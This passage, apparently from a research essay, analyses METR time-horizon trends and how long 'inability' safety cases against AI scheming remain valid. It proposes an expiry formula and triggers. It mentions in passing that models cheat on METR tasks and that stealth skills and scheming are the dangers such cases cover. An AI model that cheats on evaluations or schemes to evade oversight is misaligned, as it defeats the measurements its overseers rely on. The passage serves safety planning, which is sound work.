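Estimates of L are rough, but even a large error in L changes the number of doublings only slightly. If the true L is four times the estimate, H needs two more doublings, since log₂(4L / H) = log₂(L / H) + 2. That adds about six months if the doubling time is 89 days, eight months if it is four months, and 14 months if it is seven months. Anyone who claims that the argument will last for many years has to show that L is hundreds of times longer than H or that growth will slow down.

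Errors in H work the same way. METR has three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR treats cheating. At 11.3 hours, the model is 3.9 doublings from a work month. At 71 hours, it is 1.2 doublings away, and at over 270 hours, it has already passed a work month. With a four-month doubling time, the model would reach a work month in 15.5 months on the first figure and five months on the second.

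Requiring more reliability also delays the date when the argument expires. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated from METR's 2025 data that an 80% horizon is about a quarter as long as a 50% horizon, and that a 99% horizon is about a hundredth as long. If horizons double every four months, the delays are eight months (two doublings) and 27 months (6.6 doublings). The gap between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons was wider, at 3.4 doublings. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring more reliability postpones the end of the argument by a fixed amount but doesn't prevent it.

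The date comes earlier if a lower success rate is enough to make an AI dangerous. When many copies can try a plan, a 10% chance of success may already be too high. The logistic curve fitted to Opus 4.5 reaches 10% at a length 5.5 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, and the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 reaches it 2.9 doublings beyond. With a four-month doubling time, the date moves 22 months earlier under the logistic curve and 12 months earlier under the Weibull curve. The choice of success rate can therefore move the date by more than a fourfold error in L, which moves it by eight months.

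### A check against the past

METR measured a time horizon of 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. A horizon of one work month was 6.6 doublings longer. Ten months later, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, an increase of 3.2 doublings. That was about half of the increase needed to reach a work month, at an average of one doubling every three months.

Applying the seven-month doubling time to Opus 4 would have given a horizon of about 4.5 hours by March 2026 and one work month in spring 2029. METR's own 2025 extrapolation put the work month in 2030. The comparison is less certain because Mythos Preview's figure comes from the part of the scale where METR's measurements are unreliable. But even if its horizon were 12 hours, the estimate for Opus 4.6 a month earlier, it would be more than twice as long as expected.

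People who knew the trend well also underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews forecasts she made on 14 January. She noted that just under two doublings a year would bring the horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally because the estimate was so uncertain, but she concluded that her software forecasts had been much too conservative.

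### Where the doubling times come from

In a March 2025 paper, METR found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding long tasks and removing some flawed ones, it found doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A later correction to its fitting program would lengthen the 89-day figure by only a few days.

Much of the disagreement over the doubling time comes from the choice of period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, gives growth of about ten times a year, compared with three times a year before 2024, which is equivalent to doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months. A short period picks up recent changes, but it contains fewer models,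 so one unusual release can shift the result.

Other organisations estimate that time horizons double about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 4 to 4.5 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute's figure and the AI Futures forecasts both rely on METR's measurements.

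Errors in METR's human completion times seem to matter little for the trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the trend shows.

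However, Fithian finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. The best models' horizons passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so any doubling time estimated from a period that includes those years may be too short for future doublings, and the argument may last longer than that estimate implies. Above 30 minutes, a constant doubling time is a more reasonable assumption.

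### Reasons to expect slower growth

METR's trend covers tasks whose results a program can check, and developers may run out of ways to extend that progress to other tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review's report on METR's November update, pointed out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI used chess to show how generalising from one kind of task can mislead. Researchers who measured horizons on chess would have concluded that AI systems in the early 1990s could handle tasks lasting hours or days.

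Tests on real work give this view some support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had six models attempt tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability.

Naam makes the strongest case that horizons on real work are growing slowly. He read the first monthly figures on OpenAI's research tasks, published in September, as flat. After OpenAI released figures up to October, he argued that the length of the tasks its agents complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly since June than forecasts predicted.

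OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. For this estimate, I count its two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and its four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours, and fit a logistic curve to the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a rate at which doubling would take a year and a half. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizons are well below the range of task lengths. But the calculation shows how the same agents can improve quickly by one standard and hardly at all by another. If the 80% horizon kept growing that slowly, requiring reliability would delay the argument's expiry by years.

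Even a large gap between tests and real work causes only a limited delay while growth continues. Naam acknowledges that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His 41-fold gap for Google is 5.4 doublings, or 21 months at four months per doubling. His case for a longer delay therefore depends mainly on his claim that real-world growth is slower, which OpenAI's 50% figures don't clearly support.

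Limits on computing are another reason to expect slower growth. Part of the recent progress came from using much more computing for reinforcement learning, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's total computing triples every year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 2% to 20% in one year. Computing for reinforcement learning then grows thirtyfold that year, but only threefold a year once its share can't rise any further. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, Ord similarly expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

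Agents are also expensive to use. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and nobody can sustain that rate of growth for long.

However, a slowdown in 2027 would have less effect on the shorter values of L. If the horizon doubled every four months until December 2026 and every seven months after that, it would reach a work month in August 2027, about three and a half months later than without the slowdown. It would reach a work year in September 2029, a delay of about 14 months.

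### Reasons to expect faster growth

METR's note on the limits of time horizons mentions a general argument that growth must eventually speed up. A system with fully general ability could do any task that skilled people can do, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such a system ever arrives, horizons must grow faster than exponentially before then.

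The argument has no specific expiry date, and it depends on what "skilled people can do" means. The people METR timed completed only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, partly because they got bored or had reasons to give up early. A system that failed as often as they did would have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. The comparison should therefore be with a person or team that keeps working until the job is finished.

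METR found that an exponential fitted time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because it had seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. The data are therefore a poor guide to when growth might speed up or slow down.

Small changes in the pace matter more for longer plans. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months, starting from 16 hours.

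| Each doubling takes | Months to a work month | Months to a work year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | 15 | 38 |
| the same time | 13.5 | 28 |
| 10% less time than the one before | 12 | 21 |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24). Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only 40 months in total, and the horizon would become infinite by mid-2029. According to METR's note, a similar assumption in the AI Futures Project's model can move the date of the first automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

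Growth could also speed up because AI systems help to build their successors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed very roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that forecast.

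If horizon growth sped up to the same extent, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and horizons would grow from 16 hours to a work month in seven months instead of 13.5. But the four-month figures date from spring 2026 and may already include some of the acceleration, so halving them could count that part twice.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the acceleration.

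Several forecasters shortened their estimates after the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, now seemed likely in 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting. The post advises against any plan that works only if progress is slow, or only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

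### Putting an end date on a safety case

A safety case that relies on inability should state how long it is valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not justify any such period. The company's description of the model assumed that if a model stays below an alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level the threshold is meant to warn of. With tests six months apart, the time horizon H would grow 2.8-fold between them if it doubled every four months and fourfold if it doubled every 89 days, so the threshold has to be at least that far below the dangerous level.

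The reviewers' more basic concern was that developers are trying to add the abilities whose absence the case cites as evidence. Models are more useful when they understand their own situation and have some of the skills behind stealth. Long-horizon coherence is an even clearer example, since customers pay for agents that finish long jobs. The reviewers therefore asked for the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

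METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's models came close to a dated inability argument, because its upper bound for H applied to a stated month, April 2026. Anyone relying on it after that month needed a new projection.

A cautious developer would use the highest plausible H, the lowest plausible L and the shortest plausible d, then add a factor s for better scaffolds:

Valid period = d × log₂(L / (s × H))

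Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With a doubling time of 89 days and an L of 167 hours, the argument would last 15 months with no allowance for error. It would last about six months if we used the top of METR's confidence interval (20 hours 25 minutes) and assumed a scaffold that doubles the horizon. If some route to serious harm needed only a 40-hour plan, this cautious version would never have been valid.

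The case should also state which routes to harm it covers and what access it assumes the agent will have, because extra access can suddenly shorten L. It should expire early if, for example, a model beats its projected horizon, a scaffold lengthens H more than expected, or an agent completes one of the safe proxy tasks. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed similar triggers. The case should also commit the developer to specific steps when it expires, such as restricting the model until tests or better monitoring support a new argument.

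These estimates require an upper bound on H, which METR's current tasks can't provide for the newest models. The confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating runs excluded, extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five work years. If H is that high, the valid period is zero for every L in the first table.
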